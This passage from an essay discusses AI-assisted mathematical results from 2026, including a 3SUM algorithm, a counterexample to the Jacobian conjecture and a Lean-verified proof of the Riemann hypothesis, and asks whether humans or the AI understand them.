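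Someone who has followed these steps knows that the algorithm works and can also see that it would save nothing if each product were used for only six entries, because the count would be back to two multiplications. People therefore understand this result quite well, only weeks after a machine found it. Machines also helped people understand it, because Karingula and Lovett used a large group of AI agents to look for simplifications.

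The story also bears on the first claim, that whoever understands a thing can make it. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed. They can now rebuild and change the algorithm, but they didn't find it. So if the first claim is true in mathematics, it is true only of remaking something after someone else has shown how.

### A counterexample with one part unexplained

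The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that turn a list of numbers into a new list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. Suppose we can always recover the original numbers from the new ones if we already know roughly what the originals were. The conjecture was that we can then recover them without knowing this.

In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a map of three numbers that is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. He credited Claude Fable with work that led to the map. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the counterexample with another proof checker, but a person can also check it by hand. A short calculation shows that the map meets the conjecture's condition. The map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point,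 (−1/4, 0, 0), so nobody who is given only that point can tell which of the three it came from.

This proves that the conjecture is false but doesn't explain why. For the condition to hold, more than a thousand terms have to cancel, and the formulas contain far fewer adjustable numbers than that. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote on his blog, What's new, that this looks like a "massive miracle". Others soon found a geometric explanation, which he rewrote for himself in the post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), trying to rely on as few miracles as possible.

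Tao's explanation begins with school algebra. If we multiply x − 1 by (x − 2)(x − 3), we get a cubic that is zero at 1, 2 and 3. Given only the cubic, we can't tell whether the linear factor was x − 1, x − 2 or x − 3. But if we know that it was close to x − 1, it must be x − 1. Multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one, provided the two are never zero at the same place, is therefore a map that we can reverse only if we know roughly what the factors were, which is the property a counterexample needs.

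A linear and a quadratic expression have five coefficients between them, but the map has to start from ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao therefore imposes two conditions on the coefficients, which leaves a three-dimensional shape. The shape looks curved and complicated, but with the right conditions it is equivalent to ordinary space. He proves this by calculation and says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it. So he understands why the map can be reversed, but only with a hint, while for the equivalence to ordinary space he mostly knows that the calculation works.

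### A proof that nobody can yet explain

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which tightly limits how far the number of primes up to any given size can differ from a known estimate. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it for 167 years. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note. The next day, the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's library of mathematics, and the organisation that develops Lean declared "full confidence" that the proof is correct.

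Alpöge hasn't released a version for people to read. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he first said it would be more than 250,000 pages long, then admitted that he was joking and the real figure is about 60,000. He chose the approach, and Claude worked out some of the most important steps. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, he wrote that he was not yet an expert in those parts and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

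This proof is a counterexample to the claim that whoever makes a thing understands it, and it comes from the subject Vico thought suited his principle best. Vico said we can prove things in geometry because we make them. Alpöge had a large part in making this proof, and he says he doesn't fully understand it.

Almost everyone already believed that the hypothesis was true, so mathematicians mainly wanted to know why. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof that one doesn't fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge by imagining a library of every possible book. He wrote that Alpöge had found the one containing the proof and that the work could now begin.

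In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede point out that in the past, someone who proved a theorem had to grasp the ideas that made it true. Mathematicians could share a proof and check it without having to trust anyone. De Toffoli and Duede think the flood of machine-written proofs might lead mathematicians to replace the ideal of a formal proof that a computer can check with a new one.

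They are right that the code doesn't yet do what mathematicians want a proof to do, but "empty" seems too strong. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now rely on them even if no one understands why it is true. It is clearer to say that the hypothesis is proved but people don't yet understand the proof than to withhold the word "proof". Tao's rule allows for this. He thinks that a proof no human can explain is incomplete even if a computer has verified it, and that authors shouldn't publish a result until they can give a clear, expert talk about it.

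The gap may close quickly. Alpöge expects most of the argument to become unnecessary once someone finds a simpler one, and the 3SUM algorithm became much easier to follow within weeks. But Alman and Vassilevska Williams received that algorithm in a form two people could study, and nobody has tried to digest anything close to 60,000 pages.

### Whether the machine understood

The third question is the hardest because a correct proof could have been found in several ways. Tony Zador compares Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching much further ahead than a person can. Zador, who says he is not a mathematician, writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the proof seems to have needed no new kind of mathematics. Alpöge has said that his code "is full of garbage", as one would expect from a search that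 stopped at the first thing that worked.

But a blind search could not have found a proof this long, so Claude must have had some way of telling promising steps from hopeless ones. Whether that amounts to understanding depends on how it did this, which nobody has yet traced.

Alpöge's description of his work with Claude, quoted by thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives some evidence that Claude had grasped a connection. Mathematicians had long ago proved a simpler relative of the hypothesis, using polynomials that are zero many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this, so Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in a long chain of transformations. Claude suggested how long the chain should be, reasoning from what each link had to do. If Alpöge's account is accurate, Claude used the reason the old proof worked to decide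 what the new one needed. Alison Hills's account of understanding requires this sort of ability to carry a reason over from one case to a similar one.

The 3SUM result is in one way better evidence, because no person was guiding the model. It found that the problem it was supposed to rely on was easier than people thought. It first found an algorithm for typical cases and then extended it to the hardest ones. A system that had found a formula by chance would have had trouble extending it.

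AI proofs also differ from human ones in consistent ways. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared which earlier results the proofs cite. Separate AI proofs resembled one another nearly twice as much as they resembled human proofs, and AI was more likely to differ from people on propositions with more complex proofs. Earlier research found that AI proofs are wordy and tend to use algebra rather than geometric insight. This might mean that the models miss the ideas that people find illuminating, or that they find different ideas illuminating. We can't tell which from the style of the proofs, since two people who both understand a theorem may prove it differently.

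Asking Claude how it found a proof wouldn't settle whether it understood the proof either, since it misdescribed how it had added two small numbers. Mathematicians could learn more by weakening one of the theorem's assumptions, asking Claude which step of the proof would fail first, and checking the answer in Lean. They could also ask Claude to explain the main idea in two pages and see whether an expert could rebuild part of the argument from those pages alone.

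The second test is close to the one Krenn and colleagues proposed, in which a machine teaches a human expert. Experts came to understand the 3SUM algorithm Claude had found, though they did much of the work themselves. Claude hasn't passed such a test on the Riemann hypothesis, since even Alpöge, who worked with it throughout, can't yet fully explain the proof.
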